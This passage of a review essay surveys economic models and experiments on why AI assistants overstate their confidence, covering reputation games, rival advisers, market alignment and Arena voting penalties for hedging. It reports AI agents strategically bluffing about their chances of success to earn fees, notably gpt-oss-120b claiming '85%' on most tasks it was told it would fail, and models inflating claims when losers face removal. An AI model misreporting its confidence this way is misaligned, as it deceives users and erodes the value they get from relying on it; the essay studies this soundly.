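A bonus paid only for success would make the expert bolder. In the first example, a bonus of 1 lowers the threshold from 67% to 50%. A fee paid whether or not the advice works, which Lukyanov and Vlasova don't include, would have a larger effect. If the reputational stakes stayed the same, a fee of 1 would lower the threshold to 33%, and a fee of 2 would lead the expert to recommend the risky option no matter how low its chance of success.

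### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns this kind of fee. A user has two tasks, one after the other, each worth 1 to her if it succeeds. She can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.5, or pay the agent 0.1 to attempt it. (These are the values in the experiment, but the proofs are more general.) Doing the work herself leaves her with 0.5, so delegating makes sense only if the agent has more than a 60% chance of success.

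The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and it knows which kind it faces. A high-ability agent finds 80% of tasks easy, while a low-ability agent finds 20% easy. An agent of either ability can be honest or strategic. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, and a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. The user doesn't know the agent's type, but starts with some belief about its honesty and ability.

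In each round, the agent says "85%" or "15%" and the user decides whether to delegate. If she does, the agent collects its fee and she sees whether it succeeded. Otherwise, she doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded.

In the second round, a strategic agent has no later fee to lose, so if the user is willing to act on "85%", it says "85%" whatever the task. In the first round, it has to consider that a failure might cost it the second fee.

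Suppose that even strategic agents reported honestly in the first round and the user expected them to. She would then take "85%" as proof of an easy task. If the agent failed, she would assume the task was among the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong, and would think no worse of the agent's honesty. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore say "85%", collect the fee and avoid suspicion. The claim would also make it look more able, since able agents get more easy tasks. Because each strategic agent would have a reason to lie, they cannot all report honestly in equilibrium.

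How often a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on how a failure would affect the user's trust. The table assumes that the user delegates only when she hears "85%".

| What happens to the user's trust after a bluff | When the agent bluffs on every hard task |
|---|---|
| It survives even a failure | Always |
| It survives a success but not a failure | When the current fee matters more than 0.85 times as much as the next |
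| It is gone whatever the outcome | When the current fee matters more than the next |

The 0.85 is the chance of failing a hard task. In the middle row, an agent that bluffs about a hard task earns the current fee for certain but loses the next one 85% of the time. An agent that admits the task is hard gives up the current fee but keeps the next, because if every strategic agent is bluffing, only an honest one would admit it.

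An agent that the user considers 90% likely to be honest and 90% likely to be able falls in the top row. She would excuse its failure as bad luck, so it can bluff every time. Lukyanov and Vlasova find the opposite, that a good reputation makes experts cautious. They assume that an expert earns nothing just for having its advice followed and that visible failures hurt eminent experts the most.

With even odds on both honesty and ability, the agent is in the middle row. If it cares enough about the next fee, it no longer bluffs on every hard task, but in the model it still bluffs on about 65% of them. Admitting that a task is hard makes the agent look less able, and if bluffing were rare, it would lose the next job as a result. As bluffing becomes more common, an admission becomes stronger evidence of honesty. At a rate of about 65%, the two effects offset each other. If the agent cares even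 more about the next fee, that changes how readily the user trusts it after an admission, but not how often it bluffs.

An agent can also understate its chances, by saying "15%" about an easy task. This helps the agent only if the user treats "15%" as at least as good a sign as "85%". Honest agents always say "85%" about easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber honest ones. Arghal and colleagues prove that understatement requires the user to put the chance of honesty below one half. Even then, the agent also overstates its chances on some hard tasks. So the model gives little reason to expect an assistant that only understates its chances.

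### One model's answers, and what they would cost

To see what a real system would do, Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The prompt explained the payoffs, told the model that it was strategic and highly able, and stated its true chance of success on the task. The researchers collected 4,000 responses across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee. Since the prompt stated the true chance, a mistaken estimate could not explain any overconfidence.

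It claimed "85%" on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It made the same claim on 98% of easy tasks, so nearly all the distortion was upward. The prompt also asked it to estimate its earnings from each report, and when the estimates differed, it chose the report with the higher estimate 95% of the time.

The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. It bluffed 72% of the time in situations where a strategic agent should always bluff. In cases where the user was certain to accept an "85%" claim, it estimated the chance that she would at only 68% on average. It also factored in the risk of losing her trust when she would have given it the next job even after a failure. According to the theory, a model that predicted the user better would bluff more.

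The result depends a good deal on the instructions, which told the model to maximise its payoff and said that a strategic agent's report did not have to match the truth. Across five versions of the wording, the bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86%. The result therefore shows what one model does when its instructions allow it to mislead, not whether it would do so unprompted. The model also had only two reports to choose from, so it couldn't add a few points as the models in *Truthful AI Advisors* did.

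A second test used real multiple-choice mathematics questions and let the model state any confidence from 0% to 100%. The model answered each question once normally and once inside the game, where it had to judge its own chance of being right.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
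| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

Overconfidence doubled, but more of the increase came from lower accuracy than from higher stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell. The last row is clearer evidence that the incentive did harm, because the model's confidence became a much poorer guide to which answers were right. In the game, more than half of its confidence reports were exactly 100%. When it stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

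Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much users would lose over both rounds because of the bluffing measured in the first test. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew how the agent reported and responded as well as possible could recover only 29% of that loss, so she would still lose about 48% of the original gains.

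Shrewdness helps so little because a user who knows how often agents bluff still can't tell which claims are bluffs. In a simplified case, all agents are strategic, half of 100 tasks are easy, and the agents bluff on 56% of the hard ones. The user hears "85%" about 78 tasks, of which 50 are easy and 28 are hard. About 47 of the 78 would succeed, or 59.9%, just below the 60% she needs, so a shrewd user does everything herself. A trusting user delegates all 78, gaining 12.5 in total on the easy tasks and losing 12.6 on the hard ones. Both end up about where they would have been without the agent, whereas an honest agent would have saved each of them 12.5.

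More capable agents do less damage because they face fewer hard tasks. When all agents are strategic, the trusting user loses 562% of the potential gains if no agents have high ability, and 36% if all of them do. (A loss above 100% means that she would be better off without the agent.) Even high-ability agents leave her well short of what honest reports would provide.

This game has no rival agent. The user's only alternative is to do the work herself, so the overclaiming comes from a fee that doesn't depend on success and from failures that can be mistaken for bad luck. The advisers in Radzevick and Moore's fixed pairs were also overconfident without rivals. A second agent would give the user another one to hire, and it might contradict the first.

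### When one error ends the relationship

The user in the Confidence Game forgives some failures because honest agents fail too. *Agentic AI and hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) considers a harsher rule, under which a hallucination that reaches the user ends the interaction and the agent loses everything it would have earned from continuing. In the paper's competitive market, AI agents buy answers from generative models and resell them to users, some of whom care more about accuracy than others. An agent can check an answer before selling it, but checking is costly and users can't see whether it did.

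This threat makes checking worthwhile for agents even though nobody can observe whether they check. When agents discount future income, the market has a single reputational equilibrium. Agents check more and charge more when a larger share of users care strongly about accuracy. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that agents will verify answers more seriously in fields such as law and medicine.

The more the agent stands to lose, the more checking the threat can support. Suppose an agent earns 1 per answer and values income from the next sale at 95% of income now. It hallucinates in 10% of unchecked answers and 2% of checked ones. If every hallucination ends the relationship, the agent does better by checking as long as it costs less than 0.52 per answer. If the agent values income from the next sale at only half of income now, that limit falls to 0.07. The threat would not work if competition pushed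 prices down to costs, because the agent would have no profit to lose.

Detection matters just as much. If users discover only one hallucination in ten, a patient agent will pay no more than 0.13 per answer for checking, a quarter of what it would pay if they caught them all. (Seller ratings that depend on complaints have the same weakness.)

The rule also does little for an assistant that is honest about its uncertainty. Assistants A and B are each wrong about three questions in ten, so users who left after the first error they discovered would abandon both at the same rate. A could keep its customers longer by checking more of its answers, but saying "70%" while B says "95%" would not help it keep them.

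## When rivalry between advisers makes them truthful

Legal and political thinkers have long expected rivalry between speakers to bring out the truth. The slides for Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in persuasion* cite First Amendment law, rules on media ownership and adversarial courts. Two papers from 2026 make a strong case that rivalry could also make AI systems more truthful, one where the user knows enough to spot some wrong answers and one where she can measure which assistant serves her best.

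### An expert, a quack and a judge

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a judge who must choose between two speakers, an expert who knows the answer to a question and a quack who knows nothing about it. The speakers know which one is the expert, but the judge thinks each is equally likely to be. She wants to choose the expert, and each speaker wants to be chosen. In the paper's main application, the speakers are two chatbots, only one of which has the source or tool needed to answer the question, and the judge is a person comparing their answers.

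Suppose the answer is a number equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The judge has her own estimate, which may be off by up to 25 in either direction. The speakers answer at the same time, and she considers an answer plausible if it lies within 25 of her estimate.

An expert who tells the truth always gives a plausible answer, so if only one answer is plausible, the judge knows who the expert is. If both are plausible, and the quack's answers are spread over the scale in the same way as the true ones, she can't tell the expert from the quack. How she chooses in these cases determines what the quack will say.

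If the judge tosses a coin, the quack does best by saying 50, because her estimate is within 25 of 50 more often than of any other number. But a judge who knows that the quack always says 50 will not toss a coin and will instead reject anyone who says 50. So a coin toss can't be part of an equilibrium with a truthful expert.

The quack has a reason to prefer 50 unless the judge favours the answer further from the middle when both are plausible. Answers further from the middle are less often plausible, and the table shows how strongly she must favour them to make up for that.

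| Quack's answer | How often it is plausible | How often it wins with coin tosses | How often the judge must pick it when it is plausible | How often it then wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 41.7% | 20.8% |
| 25 or 75 | 43.8% | 21.9% | 47.6% | 20.8% |
| 0 or 100 | 25% | 12.5% | 83.3% | 20.8% |

The quack now does equally well with any answer, so he is willing to spread his answers over the whole scale. The judge loses nothing by favouring the more extreme answer, because she does so only when both speakers are equally likely to be the expert. She identifies the expert with certainty 58.3% of the time and is right in half of the remaining cases, so she picks the expert 79.2% of the time.

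Despite this premium, the expert does not gain by exaggerating. Suppose the true answer is 75. Under one of the selection rules that Hörner and Onuchic construct, telling the truth wins 77.1% of the time. If the expert says 100 instead, his answer is plausible only half the time. He would win at most 71.9% of the time, even if the judge always chose him when neither answer was plausible. Saying 50 would win at most 68.8% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that the truth is the expert's best report whatever the answer is.

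They also prove that no other equilibrium, and no rule announced in advance, would let the judge pick the expert more often. A longer debate between the speakers wouldn't help either. Rivalry can make the speakers truthful here, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be, because the same game has worse equilibria, including one in which neither speaker conveys anything and the judge chooses at random.

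Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts, by contrast, moved their reports toward what the evaluator already expected. Their evaluator only forms an opinion of the expert. The judge here also has to make a choice, which she can use to reward the less expected of two equally credible answers. If the speakers' rewards matched her beliefs, those answers would earn the same, and the quack would again have a reason to stay near the middle.

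The judge picks the expert more often when she knows more herself. She does so 88.5% of the time if her own estimate is never off by more than 12.5, but only 66.7% of the time if it can be off by 50. People who know least about a subject, and probably need an assistant most, therefore get the least help from rivalry in identifying the better one.

### Surprising answers and confident answers

An "extreme" answer in this game is one far from what the judge expects before anyone speaks, not necessarily an overconfident one. The speakers give answers without saying how sure they are, so the result gives no reason to favour an assistant that says "95%" over one that says "70%". Stating the expected answer very confidently would not give a speaker any advantage.

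Rivalry also does not make the quack admit his ignorance. He has no way to say "I don't know", and he answers as firmly as the expert. This overclaiming wins him about one contest in five. If the advisers are chatbots, the quack is the one without the source, and every made-up answer in this equilibrium comes from it.

The judge also has to choose one of the speakers. Hörner and Onuchic note that if she could reject both and commit to a rule in advance, she could identify the expert perfectly, because both speakers know who the expert is. Real AI systems may know much less about each other.

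Assistants A and B don't fit these roles, since each is right 70% of the time, but the paper extends the result to two partly informed speakers. The better-informed one still reports his evidence truthfully if the other's evidence is a degraded copy of his. The proof doesn't cover speakers with independent evidence, and two models with different training data may be closer to that case.

The judge's tie-breaking rule is a more serious weakness. She gains nothing by favouring the surprising answer, so she could just as well use another rule. A real user with two plausible answers may choose the one that sounds surer, as most of Price and Stone's students did with financial advisers. If both speakers can sound equally sure without penalty, their tone doesn't help her choose, so she picks more or less at random. The quack then has a reason to give the answer she expects.

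Reputation has a similar effect. Suppose the judge starts out 60% sure that one speaker is the expert. In the equilibrium that Hörner and Onuchic describe, that speaker keeps his answers between about 17 and 83 if he is the quack, while a less trusted quack still uses the whole scale. They infer that a chatbot with a strong reputation but no access to the right source should make safer, more agreeable errors than an unknown chatbot. Users would presumably find those errors harder to notice.

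### When the providers' biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers AI providers that care about what the user does with their advice, unlike the expert and the quack, who care only about winning. In its example, a doctor consults medical models made or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment, but it also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs.

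Suppose two companies each value a treatment exactly as the doctor does, plus 0.2 if it uses the company's own drug. Neither company's values match hers, but the average of the companies' values is her value plus 0.1, whichever drug she prescribes. Because that bonus is the same for both drugs, the average ranks them exactly as she does.

Collina and colleagues call this market alignment. If the user does *a* when the true situation is *y*, she gets *u*(*a*, *y*) and provider *i* gets *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*). The condition is that some set of non-negative weights *w*ᵢ adding up to 1, and some constant *c*, satisfy

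|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

for every action and every situation. In the example, each weight is 0.5, *c* is −0.1 and *ε* is 0. No single provider has to be close to the user, provided that some mix of them is.

To see why this helps her, suppose both companies' models withhold something and the doctor ends up with worse treatments than she could have chosen. Either company could switch to a model that tells her everything, and she would use it. Her results would improve, so the average of the companies' payoffs would rise. At least one company must then gain from the switch, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. If *ε* is above zero, the averages can be wrong by *ε* both before and after the switch, so she may lose up to 2*ε*.

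Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. In the first, an ideal user talks to all the assistants before acting. She gets within 2*ε* of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her, as long as such an assistant could lead her to the best action. In the second, the user reports her beliefs honestly and is more likely to choose better options, but doesn't always choose the best one. She still does nearly as well as possible if her information and the assistants' information largely substitute for each other, though the guarantee has additional error terms.

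In the third version, she tries out all the assistants, then uses only the one that gives her the best results on average. The 2*ε* guarantee holds here without any extra assumption about who knows what. Of the three versions, this one is closest to the choice a person or firm makes when signing up with one provider.

### How often the condition holds

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixes of imperfect models can match a user. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini stand in for the user and rate 1,000 moral scenarios, then created 100 imperfect "providers" by rephrasing the prompt. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider. When average human film ratings stood in for the user, the reduction was about 75%, but an unweighted average of the providers did worse than the best single one. On American polling questions, mixes of nine language models' answers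 also matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

The moral test is the weakest of these because the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, played the user and every provider. A bias in all of the model's answers would also be in the target, so it could not count as an error. The human ratings and polls avoid this problem. But all these tests check only whether a suitable mix exists, and none has providers competing.

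Collina and colleagues separately simulated competition using small tables of payoffs with up to five or six providers. Each provider began with the policy that would be best for it as a monopolist. The providers then took turns switching to any policy that would win over the user and leave the provider better off. The user always did at least as well as the theoretical guarantee, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider helped the user significantly.

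The condition might also hold because developers all try to serve users but err in different directions, so that with enough independent errors, the errors average out. But a firm guarantee can require many models. With three possible actions and ten possible situations, the paper's formula requires 355 independently trained models to be 95% sure that *ε* is at most 0.1. Fewer may be enough in practice, but their errors would still have to be independent.

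Opposite biases don't help much if the providers ignore each other. In one of the paper's examples, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant who has a two-thirds chance of being guilty. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer both know the truth, and each plans what to reveal as if the judge would hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half the guilty ones, the most that would still leave the judge willing to acquit. The judge reaches the right verdict only two thirds of the time, no better than if she had convicted everyone. If the two sides took account of each other, she would be right every time in any equilibrium.

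### Earlier results with several advisers

In *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), a decision maker consults two advisers in turn. The second adviser doesn't help if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. In that case, letting them rebut each other can bring out everything they know. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that when a question has several dimensions, two or more advisers can generally reveal everything, however far their interests are from the listener's. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) found that competition can either increase or reduce the information people get. Competing advisers are sure to reveal at least as much as they would by colluding if, roughly, each of them can add whatever the others leave out. In a laboratory experiment in another paper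 titled *Competition in Persuasion*, by Wu and Ye, two competing advisers revealed more in total than one.

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a small chance that advisers have different aims can be enough to make them truthful. Suppose a policymaker is considering a policy that is equally likely to help or harm. Each of two experts has a 1% chance of sharing her aims and a 99% chance of wanting the policy adopted even if it would do harm. With only one expert available, she makes the right decision 50.5% of the time. If both commit in advance to how they will advise her and she then consults just one, she is right every time.

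Each expert would rather be the one she consults, because the advice can then serve his aims instead of his rival's. So each has a reason to offer slightly more information than the other, until both offer everything. If she hears both experts, they have less reason to do this, and she may be right only 51% of the time. If the 1% chance falls to zero, the experts want exactly the same thing, so neither cares which of them she consults. Neither then has a reason to offer more than the other, and she is right only half the time.

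### Whether the user can tell who serves her best

The user in Collina and colleagues' game knows every provider's policy and draws the correct conclusion from whatever an assistant tells her. She would know that B's "95%" means 70%, so A and B would be equally useful to her. The guarantee therefore concerns the quality of her decisions, and an assistant can satisfy it while overclaiming in every answer.

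Someone who takes B's number at face value needs another way to find out that B serves her worse. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and she can get 0.8 for certain by doing the work herself. When A reports 70% confidence, she does the work and gets 0.8. When B reports 95%, she relies on its answer and gets 0.7 on average. If she sees every outcome, she needs about 84 questions before the gap is twice its standard error.

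But if she notices only one error in ten and counts the others as successes, B will seem to give her 0.97. Asking more questions would only make her more confident in the wrong choice. The providers would also have an incentive to improve the results she can see rather than the ones she gets. Hörner and Onuchic's judge doesn't need a history of outcomes, but she needs some knowledge of her own to check each answer against.

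Collina and colleagues also assume that providers commit to a policy before the user chooses. They argue that this is reasonable because a developer trains a model at great expense and then releases it with fixed weights, though they accept that the assumption will fit less well as agents change. But a model with fixed weights can still behave differently in different settings. In the debates that Ma and colleagues ran, the same models made more inflated claims when told that the loser would be removed. A user might therefore evaluate an assistant under low pressure and then rely on it in a contest, where it could overclaim more.

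Advisers may prefer not to commit. Gradwohl and colleagues give the example of two lobbyists who advise a regulator on electronic cigarettes. If the lobbyists commit to their policies, the regulator always makes the right decision, and each lobbyist gets the decision he wants 40% of the time. If they don't commit, they may reveal nothing, and each then gets the decision he wants half the time.

Competition can also fail to make providers truthful when each must offer everyone the same model. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers and two users who have the same needs. Each provider gains a little if one of the users learns the truth, but loses more if the other does. A public model that informs one user informs both, so neither provider gains by revealing anything. If the providers can offer each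 user a separate model, each user has one provider that gains by informing her, and the guarantee holds again. In this example, account-based assistants would serve people better than models that treat everyone alike.

### If every provider gains from sounding sure

Even the drug companies share one bias, because neither earns anything when the doctor prescribes no drug. The average of their values includes a bonus of 0.1 for either drug and none for leaving the patient untreated. With equal weights, the smallest possible *ε* is 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1. Adding more drug companies wouldn't remove this bias, because they wouldn't earn anything from an untreated patient either.

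AI providers may have a similar common interest in people relying on AI. Suppose each earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to any assistant, whether or not the task succeeds. Then no mix of the providers' interests distinguishes success from failure. With the Confidence Game's numbers, the user gets 0.9 from a delegated task that succeeds and −0.1 from one that fails, so *ε* is at least 0.5 and the guarantee allows the user to lose 1, the entire difference between the two outcomes.

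That game's simplified case, with 100 tasks, half of them easy and half hard, shows what the providers would do. The user knows how often the assistants bluff and delegates only if a claim of "85%" is right often enough to be worth acting on. The assistants can then say "85%" about all the easy tasks and 27 of the hard ones without losing her trust. She delegates 77 tasks and gains 0.35 in total compared with doing everything herself, whereas honest assistants would have gained her 12.5. A provider that switched to honesty would win her over, but she would then delegate only 50 tasks and all the providers would earn less, so a hundred assistants with this interest would serve her no better than one.

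The result changes if a provider earns a fee only when the user chooses its assistant. Two assistants that each bluff on 27 hard tasks would share her 77 tasks. If one cuts its bluffs to 26, she prefers it and gives it all 76. The other then has a reason to go below 26, and this continues until neither bluffs and they share the 50 easy tasks. An assistant that bluffs after that loses all her tasks. The providers' motive is unchanged, but only one of them can win each task, as with the expert and the quack.

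*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) shows that when sellers each know the quality of their own proposal and compete for one customer, each seller discloses more as the number of rivals grows. Disclosure becomes complete as that number approaches infinity.

Competition pushes the assistants toward honesty only if the user compares how often each one bluffs. If she compares only their claims about the task in front of her, she will choose an assistant that says "85%" about a hard task over one that admits to 15%. Each provider then has a reason to bluff on all 50 hard tasks.

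## What wins votes in chatbot arenas

In a chatbot arena, people compare two anonymous AI answers and vote, and the votes become a ranking. These users normally compare only the claims in front of them. The best-known arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. It counts more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI lab uses its leaderboard, and its paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

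A voter types a question, sees answers from two models side by side, and picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't hold a model's past errors against it. This puts them in much the same position as the people in Sah and colleagues' experiment who received no feedback. Those people followed confident advisers much more closely than modest ones. Sounding sure has a much smaller effect in real arena votes. If arena voters behaved like the people in the experiment, assistant B would easily beat assistant A.

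### From votes to a ranking

Arena ranks chatbots using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength, because win rates alone would overrate chatbots that happened to meet weak opponents. If X has strength *s* and Y has strength *t*, X wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*t* − *s*)). Arena chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely.

Suppose X beats Y in 60% of their contests, and Y beats Z in 60% of theirs. Each has odds of 1.5 to 1, and the statistical model multiplies them to predict odds of 2.25 to 1 for X against Z, or a 69% chance, even if X and Z have never been compared. This works only if preferences are consistent in that way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) adds that the contests must be a fair sample and that a chain of contests must connect every chatbot to every other.

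Strengths are in logits. Arena puts them on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so 0.10 logits is about 17 points. Near the top, that can move a model up several places. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the rankings, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in mid-November with 1527 points. Fourth place had 1511, and only two points separated seventh from tenth. With 17 more points, the seventh-place model would have tied for second.

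A ranking built this way includes everything voters respond to, including length and layout. Style control tries to take some of that out by adding features of the answers to the calculation. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, give the formula:

P(X wins) = *σ*(*s* − *t* + *γ*₁Δ*f*₁ + *γ*₂Δ*f*₂ + …)

Here *σ* is the function that converts logits into a probability, each Δ*f* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length, and each *γ* is the value voters seem to place on that feature. The strengths *s* and *t* now measure the preference that remains. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced this method for Chatbot Arena in 2024 to control for length and Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. Chen and colleagues published a control for sentiment in 2025, but neither control covers hedging.

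Suppose B's confident manner gives it a 0.10-logit advantage over A with arena voters. B would then lead A by 17 points in the raw ranking, and adding stated confidence to the formula could close the gap. But A sounds equally sure in all of its answers, and so does B. If every model were like that, we couldn't tell from the votes whether voters liked confidence or just liked particular models. The calculation needs models that sound surer in some answers than in others.

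### The price of a hedge

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much hedging reduces an answer's chance of winning. The paper examines how much a service could gain by matching answers to users' tastes, and two of the thirteen style features it measures are kinds of hedging. It analyses 128,317 English-language contests between 105 models, drawn from two sets of votes that Arena released, one for summer 2024 and one for spring and summer 2025.

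A language model, GLM 5.2, first scored the factual accuracy of all 256,634 answers from 0 to 10, ignoring style and helpfulness. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, labelled the tone of each answer, with labels including "tentative hedging" (18% of answers) and "assertive hedging" (47%). A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the vote, with a separate term for each chatbot's general appeal. It allows tastes to vary, so it gives both an average and a spread for each feature. It also allows the value of accuracy to differ between users and between prompts.

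Among answers judged equally accurate, tentative hedging carried an average penalty of 0.10 logits and assertive hedging a penalty of 0.05. The table compares these penalties with the effects of other differences between two otherwise similar answers.

| The favoured answer | Advantage in logits | In Arena points | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no assertive hedging; its rival does | 0.05 | 9 | 51% |
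| Has no tentative hedging; its rival does | 0.10 | 17 | 52.5% |
| Scores 10 for accuracy against 9 | 0.13 | 23 | 53% |
| Contains a table | 0.16 | 28 | 54% |
| Scores 10 for accuracy against 7 | 0.29 | 50 | 57% |
| Is one standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 68 | 60% |
| Scores 7 for accuracy against 3 | 1.0 | 175 | 73% |

Voters care about accuracy, but mainly about avoiding bad answers. A perfect answer beats one with a minor error only 57% of the time, less often than a long answer beats a shorter one. Gross fabrication loses votes. A typical voter almost never chooses an answer that the judge scored 0, such as one in which an assistant claimed to have watched a video it could not open and invented a timestamp. However, only about 1% of answers score that low.

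The 17-point penalty for tentative hedging is about a third of the difference between a 10 and a 7. A model that hedged in every answer could make up for it by raising one answer in three from 7 to 10. Few models lose the full 17 points, because few hedge all the time. A model that hedged tentatively at the average rate, in 18% of its answers, would gain only about 3 points by stopping. That could move it up several places where scores are close, but it is less than the margin of error. In the early September edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), even the leading model, with 27,189 votes, had a margin of 5 points either way.

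Sounding categorical may not help either. Fradkin and colleagues never define their two hedging labels, even in the appendix, and "assertive hedging" is nearly a contradiction in terms. One of their instructions for tailoring answers to simulated users was "Keep claims measured rather than categorical", which suggests that the assertive label covers categorical statements. If so, voters mildly preferred answers that were neither categorical nor tentative. A model that replaced all its tentative wording with categorical wording would gain 0.05 logits for each answer it changed, half the advantage assumed for assistant B.

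### Voters who prefer the hedge

Users differ widely around the average penalty of 0.10 logits for tentative hedging. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the taste for it has a standard deviation of 0.30 logits across users. If tastes follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, about 37% of users are more than a third of a standard deviation above the average and therefore like tentative hedging. The same calculation gives about 45% who like assertive hedging.

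The 37% is a rough estimate. Lowering the standard deviation by its standard error of 0.14 changes the share to 27%, and raising it by the same amount changes the share to 41%. The votes also don't show whether the spread comes from differences between people. Arena links few votes to the same voter, so some of the spread may come from individuals who want caution about a medical question and a straight answer about a recipe.

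How voters judge answers may depend on the question. Fradkin and colleagues summarised each prompt with three scores. When one of these scores was a standard deviation above average, voters gave about 15% more weight to accuracy, and the penalty for tentative hedging rose from 0.10 to about 0.15. Voters may therefore tolerate hedging least when they care most about getting the right answer, though the researchers do not say what kinds of prompt score high on this measure.

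Because users disagree about hedging, a sizeable minority may choose a calibrated assistant for its caution. The disagreement also gives services a reason to adjust their caution to each user. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulations, a service that picked among ten models' answers according to each user's tastes beat the best single model 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a service that knew only the prompt. Telling a single model what the user liked worked about as well. Most of that gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, so hedging played a minor part. Still, an assistant that learned to drop its hedges for one user and keep them for another would report different confidence on the same evidence.

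### Whether the hedges were warranted

The vote data cannot show which hedges were warranted. Suppose two assistants are asked for the date of a treaty, and both correctly answer, "I think it was 1648." The hedge is needless from the first, which has seen the date in several reliable sources, but honest from the second, which is guessing. A judge who sees only the answers would score and label them identically. To tell the two hedges apart, researchers would have to measure each model's evidence, or at least how often its hedged answers are right.

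Fradkin and colleagues also estimate a single hedging penalty for all answers, right or wrong. Voters might dislike a hedge on a correct answer but forgive an error more readily when the assistant had expressed doubt. Sah and colleagues' participants similarly rated an inaccurate adviser as more credible when the adviser had been modest. The vote model's single average penalty would hide such a difference between right and wrong answers. Letting the penalty vary with the accuracy score would be a simple way to test for it.

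Even "equal judged accuracy" is approximate. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the first on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high 81% of the time, but it agreed on only 46% of the answers the first judge had rated middling. If tentative answers tend to contain errors that the judge misses and voters notice, some of the 0.10 is a penalty for being wrong. The bias could also run the other way. The scoring instructions penalize unsupported claims, so a hedge may raise an answer's accuracy score, and the method would then attribute some of the hedge's benefit to accuracy.

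None of this evidence is experimental. Nobody took an answer, added "I'm not certain" and showed the two versions to different voters. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and people who vote on Arena for free may have different tastes from people who pay for an assistant and rely on it.

### Confidence and correctness in the same votes

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether voters prefer the more confident answer. They took 10,000 English conversations from Arena's summer 2024 data and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick which of the two answers in each showed more of a given trait, such as making confident statements. They measured how well those picks matched the human votes.

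The measure, called strength, runs from −1 to 1. It multiplies how far agreement with the vote exceeds chance by how often the two answers differ on the trait. Confident statements scored +0.10, the score a trait would get if one answer showed more of it in half the contests and that answer won 60% of those. Factual correctness scored +0.11, while acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, the same as refusing to answer. The most favoured traits were structured formatting (+0.17) and length (+0.16).

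Confidence seems to matter about as much as correctness here, but the two figures overlap. A model that knows the answer tends to state it confidently, so voters who cared only about correctness would also appear to like confidence. Findeis and colleagues compare each trait with the votes separately and warn that one trait's score may reflect another, correlated trait. Fradkin and colleagues hold accuracy, length and formatting fixed, which is probably why their result looks less favourable to bold answers. Both studies use Arena's votes from the summer of 2024, so they are not independent.

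Findeis and colleagues found much the same preference for confidence and correctness in PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations on controversial topics. In another dataset, where experts and non-experts judged the same conversations, experts had the same general preferences as non-experts, but weaker ones. For example, the preference for longer answers scored about 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, an AI judge.

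### Adjusting for style

If voters respond to presentation, correcting for it might bring a ranking closer to real ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this on Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs, using 137,293 votes and measurements of formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. They did not measure hedging.

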